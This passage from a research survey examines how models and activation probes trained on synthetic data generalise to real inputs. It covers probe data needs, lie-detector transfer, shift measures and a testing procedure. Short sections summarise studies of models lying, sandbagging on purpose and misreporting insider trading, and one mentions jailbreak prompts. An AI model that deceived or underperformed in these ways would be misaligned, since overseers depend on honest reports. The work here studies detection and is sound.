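Suppose two curves both rise from 0.5 towards 0.9 with k = 1. After 80 samples, the curve with m = 22 has reached 0.81 and the curve with m = 164 has reached 0.63. The real curves are noisier. A third of those that rose at all have a 95% interval for m that spans more than a factor of ten, so the medians are more reliable than any single estimate.

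The concept and the test source together explained 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale). The generator, the prompt and the probed model explained less than 10%. High-stakes probes also needed less data than instruction probes on three smaller models, though instruction probes barely learned anything on the smallest, which has 1 billion parameters.

### The coverage test

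The instruction tests cover six kinds of conversation and the other two concepts four each, so instruction probes might need more data simply because they have more kinds to learn. The kinds include refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document that the user supplied, and answering an earlier question again. Checkervarty tested this explanation as follows:

1. A language model labels every generated conversation with its kind.
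2. For each kind, a program makes three training sets: conversations of that kind only, the whole mixture, and the mixture without that kind.
3. Probes train on increasing amounts of each set, and the test measures their AUROC on real conversations of the chosen kind.
4. Dividing the half-gain size for the mixture by the one for the kind alone gives a ratio, R.

If a mixture contains six kinds in equal numbers and the others don't help, a probe needs six samples of the mixture to get one useful sample, so R is 6. If any kind is as useful as any other, R is 1. A separate measure, the transfer score T, is the AUROC of a probe that trains on one kind and is tested on the others from the same set. All the figures below are medians, so the columns don't divide exactly:

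| Concept | Training data | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | R | Gain kept without own kind | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Harmful | Generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Instruction | Generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 67% | 0.80 |
| High-stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Harmful | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 76% | 0.75 |
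| Instruction | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 51% | 0.59 |

Each kind is about equally easy to learn from its own examples. With generated data, instruction probes need about 1.6 times as many samples as the other probes when trained on a single kind, but about ten times as many when trained on the mixture. On a logarithmic scale, poor transfer between kinds accounts for 79% of the difference in data needs with generated data and 66% with real data.

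The number of kinds can't explain this by itself, because high-stakes and harmful both have four kinds but transfer differently. Surface differences between the conversations can't explain it by themselves either. A surgeon's notes look little like a request to a software agent, but a high-stakes probe trained on one works on the other.

One possible reason is that the topic often reveals whether a situation is high-stakes. In the instruction-following tests and most of the harmfulness tests, each user message appears with both a good and a bad reply, so recognising the topic doesn't help. Different failures to follow instructions may also have few features in common. A probe trained only on real examples of refusals scored close to chance on the other five kinds of failure, probably because it had learned to detect standard refusal wording.

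More samples also can't make up for unrealistic ones. Probes trained on generated instruction data of the right kind levelled off at a median AUROC of 0.84, while those trained on real examples reached 1.00. Better prompts can help. Claude Opus 5 read real conversations, including the test data, and wrote five prompts for each of six test sources. AUROC varied by as much as 0.23 between prompts for the same source, but prompts that stayed close to the real conversations had similar half-gain sizes.

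### How to divide 300 samples

The usual advice is to add more kinds of data rather than more samples of each kind. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early source for this advice, trained probes to tell whether an answer is correct. A probe trained on one dataset was right 82% of the time on that dataset but only 54% on eight others. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new tasks to about 70%, and ten samples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same varied data reached 78%, so leaving the model unchanged doesn't always generalise better.

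Checkervarty's results suggest when depth matters too. He estimates R from the transfer score and the number of kinds, K:

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

This is a straight line between R = 1 for perfect transfer (T = 1) and R = K for none (T = 0.5).

Take a developer who can afford 300 synthetic conversations and has listed six kinds, each with a half-gain size of 10 on its own. If T is 0.98, R is 1.2 and the mixture has a half-gain size of 12. If T is 0.60, R is 5 and the half-gain size is 50. With k = 1, the share of the possible gain after n samples is n / (n + m):

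| Training set | High transfer (T = 0.98) | Low transfer (T = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 conversations, 10 of each kind | 83% | 55% |
| 300 conversations, 50 of each kind | 96% | 86% |

If transfer is high, the developer could stop after 60 conversations and spend the rest of the budget on labelling real ones. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 examples from the intended setting improved their probes. If transfer is low, the developer should use all 300 conversations and divide them evenly among the six kinds. Using 100 on each of three kinds would raise those three to about 91% of their possible gain, but the other three would gain only the little that transfers.

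The formula is only a rough guide. It came within a factor of two of the measured R for 12 of the 14 test sources with real data, but for only 8 of 13 with generated data. For generated instruction data, it gave a median of 3.0, compared with a measured 6.3. A developer with only generated conversations may therefore need at least twice the estimate.

Using several generators improves classifiers less reliably than varying the content of the conversations. Combining conversations from all four generators raised the high-stakes classifier's average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94, but made little difference to the classifier for harmful replies. For the instruction classifier, the combined data gave worse results than Llama's conversations alone on four of the six test sources.

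### Detecting unfamiliar kinds of lie

Lie detectors have similar trouble with transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements of five types, including facts, logic and fiction. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the types of data did well on all of them, so the activations did contain a signal common to every type, but the narrower training sets weren't enough for a probe to learn it.

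Average scores can hide this weakness. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an overall AUROC of 0.94 for a detector on an 8B model and 0.98 on a 70B model. Prompts had instructed the models to tell most of the lies in the test. On lies the models told without such instructions, AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.72.

More varied training data doesn't always help. *Did you lie?* (2026) compared a standard lie detector with a version trained on more varied examples, across 31 language models. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.84 for the standard version and 0.81 for the version trained on more varied examples.

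In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied which parts of the activations carry over to new kinds of deception. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios in which Llama 3.1 8B had a chance to lie, then tested the probes on three other datasets, including one where the model reports on its own insider trading and one where it deliberately does badly on some tasks (*sandbagging*).

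The researchers divided the activations into 100 *principal components*, the directions along which the training activations vary most. They trained probes on different selections of these components, always with the role-playing data:

| Components available to the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (all activations) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen using labelled test-type examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |
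| Chosen by a language model from role-playing examples | 0.881 | 0.662 |

On the third dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The second row shows that 8 to 15 well-chosen components can nearly match a probe trained on the new kind of deception. But finding them this way requires labelled examples of that deception, which a developer often won't have.

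For the last row, a language model read the role-playing examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the difference, and rated how likely that difference was to matter outside the role-playing data. This closed 78% of the gap between the first two rows for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. The components that the ordinary probe relied on most tended to reflect wording, such as an explicit "no". Some of the useful components reflected broader behaviour, such as deflecting a question instead of giving details. As with BERT on subject-object swaps, the model had the relevant information, but the training data did too little to make the classifier use it.

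### When positive examples are rare

Developers may have thousands of ordinary conversations but only a few examples of what they want to detect. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes under this imbalance by having them detect spam emails and dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

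The email probes mostly lost this advantage on spam text messages. AUROC rose by only 0.012, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about three percentage points. The extra negatives were all emails, so the probes may have learned more from them about what ordinary emails look like than about what spam has in common across formats.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam emails based on the few real ones. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing it ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse on average, particularly when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another, and the probes seem to have started learning GPT-4o-mini's style.

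## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the nine cases, with one typical result for each. The controls are the untuned base model and a model trained on the target inputs, whose result serves as the ceiling.

| Case | Training data | New in the test | Loss or gain | Controls | Remedy that helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested sentences (SLOG) | 32,755 pairs from a grammar | Deeper nesting, new combinations | T5: over 99% on familiar kinds, 40.6% on new ones | Neither | Built-in composition rules |
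| Template-trained parsers (SCHOLAR) | Grammar examples with machine paraphrases | Real questions | 75.5%, ceiling 79.7% | Ceiling | Grammar rules for idioms |
| Database queries (OmniSQL) | 2.5 million model-generated examples plus two benchmarks | Larger databases, longer queries | 87.9% on Spider, 10.4% on part of Spider 2.0 | Base model | Synthetic data with worked solutions |
| Temporal logic (GraFT) | Robot commands from two datasets | A third dataset | 21% on Navi, 73% when training included it | Ceiling | Not tested; for prompted models, splitting the requirement into a tree |
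| Sentence inference (HANS) | 392,702 pairs written by people | Misleading word overlap | BERT: 84% on ordinary pairs, 4–16% on misleading ones | Ceiling | A few hundred edited sentences |
| Images | 100,000 generated pictures | Photographs | 9.9–45.5%, ceiling 73.0% | Ceiling; base model in some tests | More varied scenes |
| Easy to hard questions | Easy questions | Hard questions | 96% of the possible gain on ARC; much less in a later study | Both in one study | An evaluator that weights votes |
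| Multi-hop questions | 10,000 template puzzles | Questions about Wikipedia | F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.48 | Both | Reinforcement learning |
| Activation probes (instruction-following) | 590 generated conversations | Conversations from other sources | AUROC 0.71, ceiling 0.98 | Ceiling | Prompts that list the kinds of conversation |

The scores use different units, so they can't be used to rank the cases by severity. Even where the score and ceiling are both percentages, the gap between them ranges from 4 points for SCHOLAR to 63 for pictures from Qwen-Image. The gap therefore has no typical size and depends on what the simple training data leaves out.

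### Which cause explains which failure

Structures missing from the training data best explain the failures on nested sentences. The test sentences used familiar words, and at depth 3 they were no longer than some training sentences, yet the Transformers made many mistakes. A correct answer from T5 or LLaMA doesn't prove that the model generalised from SLOG's training set because, as Li and colleagues point out, its pretraining data may have included the withheld constructions. The failures on very deep centre embedding are easier to interpret, because ordinary text hardly ever contains it.

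In the template-trained parsers, structure and wording are harder to separate. Yin and colleagues' parser got 82.0% of GeoQuery questions right when the training data covered their programs and 37.6% when it didn't. But the uncovered questions also had less familiar wording, as measured by the *perplexity* of a language model fine-tuned on the synthetic questions. A perplexity of 10 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity was 7.4 on the covered real questions and 10.8 on the uncovered ones.

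Herzig and Berant's experiment separates the two causes better, because they kept the programs of the real questions and changed only the wording. Performance fell by 9 to 10 points. The multi-hop puzzles also suggest that unfamiliar wording can be fairly harmless for a pretrained model when the training data covers the number of steps required.

Identifying a shortcut requires inputs on which the shortcut gives the right answer and similar inputs on which it gives the wrong one. HANS contains both, and BERT did well only on the first kind, which difficulty alone wouldn't explain. The evidence from probes is weaker. One probe stopped flagging a harmless message when the word "emergency" was removed, but a single message doesn't show how often this happens.

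Missing information matters most for company databases and written requirements. Researchers can detect it by supplying the information and testing the model again. On BEAVER, this nearly tripled GPT-5.2's accuracy, but most of its queries were still wrong. When a requirement has two defensible readings, as some with "unless" do, only its author can say which was meant.

Output format affects a surprising number of the cases, and the errors it causes are easy to mistake for poor reasoning. COGS writes each variable as three tokens ("x", an underscore and a number). Wu and colleagues deleted the first two, which leaves the meaning unchanged, and a small Transformer's accuracy rose from 62% to 81% on sentences with a familiar name in a new role. The same deletion made no significant difference on the structural tests, so this part of the format problem is separate from the difficulty with new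 structures.

Format also explains much of Qwen2.5-1.5B's improvement on multi-hop questions and most of ReasonSTL's lead over prompted models on its own benchmark. The vision-language model that scored 0% after training on 161,000 photographs gave empty answers, so its score is little evidence of whether it could still locate objects.

Only a comparison with the base model can show whether fine-tuning damaged abilities the model already had. The clearest example is Gemma on cowpea plots, where fine-tuning improved most measures on simulated plots and worsened most on real ones. The larger OmniSQL models also fell slightly below their base models on questions that need common sense. The comparison is less useful for SLOG, because an untuned T5 has never learned the notation and would presumably fail however well it understood the sentences.

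Several of the failures have more than one possible cause, and the available experiments don't separate them. BEAVER combines unfamiliar structure, missing information and sheer difficulty, and nobody has reported a ceiling for it. Generated pictures have both a narrow range of scenes and unrealistic texture. In the study of ten difficulty levels, the solutions to the hardest maths problems were probably also written in a different style.

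### Which remedies work in more than one domain

More varied training data helped in the widest range of cases, including new noun phrases in COGS, unseen query templates, generated pictures, puzzle commands and instruction-following probes. The variety has to cover ways in which inputs in use differ from the training data. Adding 60 per cent more sentences of the existing kinds did not improve results on COGS, and a lie detector trained on more varied examples did slightly worse than the standard one.

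Recombination is more limited, because it can produce more deeply nested sentences than any in the training set, but only from rules that can be inferred. The grammar that Shaw and colleagues inferred could parse fewer than half of the harder GeoQuery questions and almost nothing in SQL. BEAVER recombined real queries successfully, but only to build a test and with experts checking every step.

Parsers with built-in composition rules gave the best results on deep nesting but failed completely on questions the rules couldn't express. The general method, in which a model labels or splits up the input and a fixed program assembles the result, has carried over to other settings better than any particular parser. Req2LTL used it successfully on spacecraft requirements. A less rigid approach is to train a model on synthetic changes to sentence structure before fine-tuning. *Strengthening Structural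 Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* reports gains on SLOG and also tests this approach on ATIS, a set of questions about flights. A specialised parser had the best published result on ATIS's test of longer questions.

Paraphrasing addresses differences in wording, but it can narrow the range of programs that the training data covers. Yin and colleagues' filter accepted only about 60% of correct paraphrases in its first round. For some programs it rejected every paraphrase, and the share of real SCHOLAR programs that appeared in the training data fell from 90.6% to 86.1%. Paraphrasing also helped less in sentence inference, where it clearly improved only one of two small models on HANS. No experiment in the nine cases isolated the effect of misspelling words or omitting punctuation in training text, although real users often do both.

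When a shortcut is known, making small edits to existing examples is the remedy that needs the least data. About 400 sentences with subject and object swapped were enough to change BERT's behaviour on several constructions. But they barely helped with passives, and the evidence comes from only one task. Researchers have tested clarification even less. The spacecraft study had encouraging results, but engineers corrected only 13 errors.

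Reinforcement learning worked well on the multi-hop puzzles, where a program could check every answer. But it hardly helped with hard maths problems or with predicting people's replies to posts, and it did worse on Sokoban than supervised fine-tuning on varied written reasoning.

Another option is to search for the model's mistakes and train on them. Checkervarty had language models write conversations meant to fool a probe, while another model judged the labels. After ten rounds, AUROC had risen by 0.12 for instruction-following, 0.05 for high-stakes situations and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. None of these probes beat the best probe trained on ordinary generated data, so a better prompt would have done as well with less effort.

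A small number of real examples helped in several domains. Gemma became more accurate with three real plots in the prompt and less accurate with three simulated ones. In Checkervarty's tests, real conversations of the right kind brought probes for all three concepts to their ceilings, which generated conversations never did.

The examples must come from the kind of input the model will receive. Adding three random MNLI pairs to the prompt made Llama 2 perform far worse on HANS. People had written those pairs too, but for MNLI, the dataset that contains the shortcut.

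### Synthetic data from several models

Developers can also seek variety by having several models write the training data. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* tests this with Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions and human-written answers. A single Llama 3.1 model wrote new answers for one version of the data, and four models from different developers each wrote some of the answers for another. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version and on the human answers.

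Fine-tuning on data from four sources made the models better at predicting new human-written answers. Their perplexity on these answers was lower than after fine-tuning on one source, and also lower than before fine-tuning.

The mixture is still only a partial substitute for human writing. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model's median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on those of other small models and 7.04 on human answers. The synthetic answers were about three times as long as the human ones, and their vocabulary grew more slowly as the text got longer.

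The experiment doesn't show why the mixture helped. The single source was always a Llama model, so the models in that condition were trained on their own output or that of closely related models. Training on text from one model in another family would show whether the benefit comes from having several sources or just from including text unlike Llama's. The researchers acknowledge that their mixed data differs in more than diversity. They didn't measure accuracy on a shifted task, so the result is only indirect evidence about generalisation.

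Mixing sources made the fine-tuned models less safe in some settings. The researchers gave them harmful requests combined with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. When the training data came from several source models, the share of the 70B model's answers that were both harmful and well written rose with the size of those source models. With a single source, that share fell between small and medium-sized source models.

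Combining generators also gave mixed results for probes, helping with only one of the three concepts. Different models may vary the wording but leave out the same kinds of conversation. A developer who knows which kinds are missing should ask for them directly, whichever model generates the data.

### Can developers predict the loss before deployment?

Developers often have real inputs before they have labels for them. If the distance between these inputs and the training data predicted the loss in performance, developers could estimate that loss without paying for labels. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested this idea in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework called LENS.

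They used WildChat, a collection of prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, together with the replies. They divided the English prompts by date, location and type of user. They defined the user types by when someone first appeared in the data and how many prompts that person sent per day. This gave 192 combinations of training and test data.

For each combination, the researchers fine-tuned one model on the training group and a second model, which served as the ceiling, on prompts from the test group. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or rated them a tie. The researchers repeated this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

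They compared the results with several measures of shift that need no labels:

- *MAUVE* turns prompts into vectors, groups similar ones and compares how often each group occurs in the two sets. It is close to 1 for similar sets and close to 0 for very different ones.
- The *Δ-score* is the probability that a random test prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a random training prompt is. It is 0.5 without a shift and lower with one.
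- *BLEU* measures how many short word sequences the two sets share.

The last two columns show how often the model trained on the other group lost to the ceiling model and how often it won:

| Training and test prompts | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From different periods | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% |
| From different types of user | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% |
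| From different locations | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – |

Seegmiller and Preum report a 73% average loss, the average of the three loss rates. This doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 73%, because a slightly worse answer counts as a loss just as a useless one does.

Within one type of shift, the measures somewhat predicted how well models performed. As the gap between training and test dates grew, MAUVE fell and models lost more comparisons. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54. A model trained on the Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on the Californian ones, while the average across locations was 88%.

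The measured size of a shift does not reliably predict the loss rate across different types of shift. Different types of user are the smallest shift by all three measures, yet the loss rate is almost as high as for different locations. The same MAUVE score of 0.54 went with a loss rate of 44% for dates and 77% for Tokyo and California. Perplexity was an even worse predictor because it hardly distinguished the shifted prompts from random samples. The researchers suspect that pretraining had already made most prompts fairly predictable.

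Part of the contrast comes from the experimental design. A model tested on month 7 might have trained on months 0 to 3, while the ceiling model it was compared with trained on months 0 to 7. About half of the ceiling model's data would then come from months the other model also trained on, which makes similar results likely. Models for different locations or types of user had no such overlap.

Repeated prompts may also have inflated the losses. The researchers noticed that heavy users of the service often sent variations of one template. They removed exact duplicates, but a ceiling model could still have trained on near-copies of its test prompts. They also didn't report how often a model loses when both models train on random samples from the same group, so the 87% is hard to interpret.

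A narrower prediction looks more feasible. Yin and colleagues changed how many groups of synthetic examples they kept at each program depth, then measured perplexity on real SCHOLAR questions without using their labels:

| Groups kept per depth | Real programs covered | Perplexity on real questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.0% | 22.0 | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 82.0% | 21.4 | 75.9% |
| 2,000 | 86.1% | 20.9 | 77.8% |
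| 4,000 | 87.4% | 20.7 | 78.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.2% | 21.5 | 75.5% |

In the last row, coverage kept rising while accuracy fell, but ranking the five training sets by perplexity gave the correct order of accuracy. On GeoQuery, the set with the lowest perplexity also gave the highest accuracy. This evidence is only suggestive, because the differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between training runs. It also covers only the choice between training sets for one application, which is easier than comparing unrelated shifts, and perplexity doesn't indicate how much accuracy will be lost.

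Checkervarty's transfer score can be computed from generated conversations alone, and it correctly ranked the three concepts by how much data they needed. It predicts the final score less well. Transfer between generated high-stakes conversations was almost perfect, but probes trained on 590 of them still averaged only 0.82 on records of software agents using tools, compared with at least 0.96 on the other three sources. Similarity between the activations of different kinds of conversation didn't explain how much data each concept needed.

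Other methods use the tested model's own outputs, such as its confidence or its agreement with other models. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) built *ODP-Bench*, a common benchmark for these methods, because earlier studies had used inconsistent tests and few real shifts. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that these outputs become less reliable under distribution shift, when the model's predictions are biased, and adds a second, more general model as a check. For example, a classifier that relies on word overlap could be confident on exactly the pairs it gets wrong.

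*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) gives more reason for optimism. It reports that the spread of a model's predictions on unlabelled data is a strong signal of how well the model suits a task. But it studies models without fine-tuning, so the signal may not hold after training on a narrow dataset.

Unlabelled inputs can therefore signal a shift and may help a developer choose between similar training sets, but they don't yet give a dependable estimate of the loss. In theory, too, two situations can look identical without labels and have very different error rates.

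### A procedure for testing a fine-tuned model

1. **Collect real inputs before generating training data.** In the OVERNIGHT study, the grammar could express only about half of the calendar questions that people made up freely. A few dozen such questions would have revealed the problem.
2. **Label a random sample, and keep it out of training.** With 100 inputs, a measured accuracy of 50% is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. With 400, the uncertainty is about 5 points. The cowpea study shows why simulated test data isn't enough.
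3. **Test the base model on the same sample.** Give it clear instructions about the output format, and score format errors separately. On the multi-hop questions, one model had almost never received credit because of its format.
4. **Estimate the ceiling.** If real examples are scarce, use cross-validation, as Checkervarty did for probes. Divide the labelled sample into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth and rotate until every part has served as the test.
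5. **Score meaning as well as exact form.** In temporal logic, ReasonSTL's large lead on exact matches disappeared when people judged the formulas.
6. **Break the score down by structure and source.** On SLOG, the cellular-automaton parser's middling averages hid patterns it always got right and patterns it always got wrong.
7. **Test suspected shortcuts in both directions.** Follow HANS and include inputs on which the shortcut works as well as inputs on which it fails. Otherwise, a model that has merely switched to answering "no" more often will look improved.
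8. **Supply missing information and test again.** On BEAVER, this showed how much of the failure came from finding the right data. For questions about company memory or paired facts, a fictional copy can serve a similar purpose. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) uses two sets of multi-hop questions with the same structure, one about real entities and one about invented ones, to separate reasoning from remembered facts.
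9. **Change one part of the training data at a time, at the model size intended for use.** OmniSQL's data helped the 7B model on Spider-DK but not the larger ones.
10. **Repeat the test for new groups of users.** In LENS, different types of user looked like a mild shift by every measure in the table, and the models still lost most of their comparisons.
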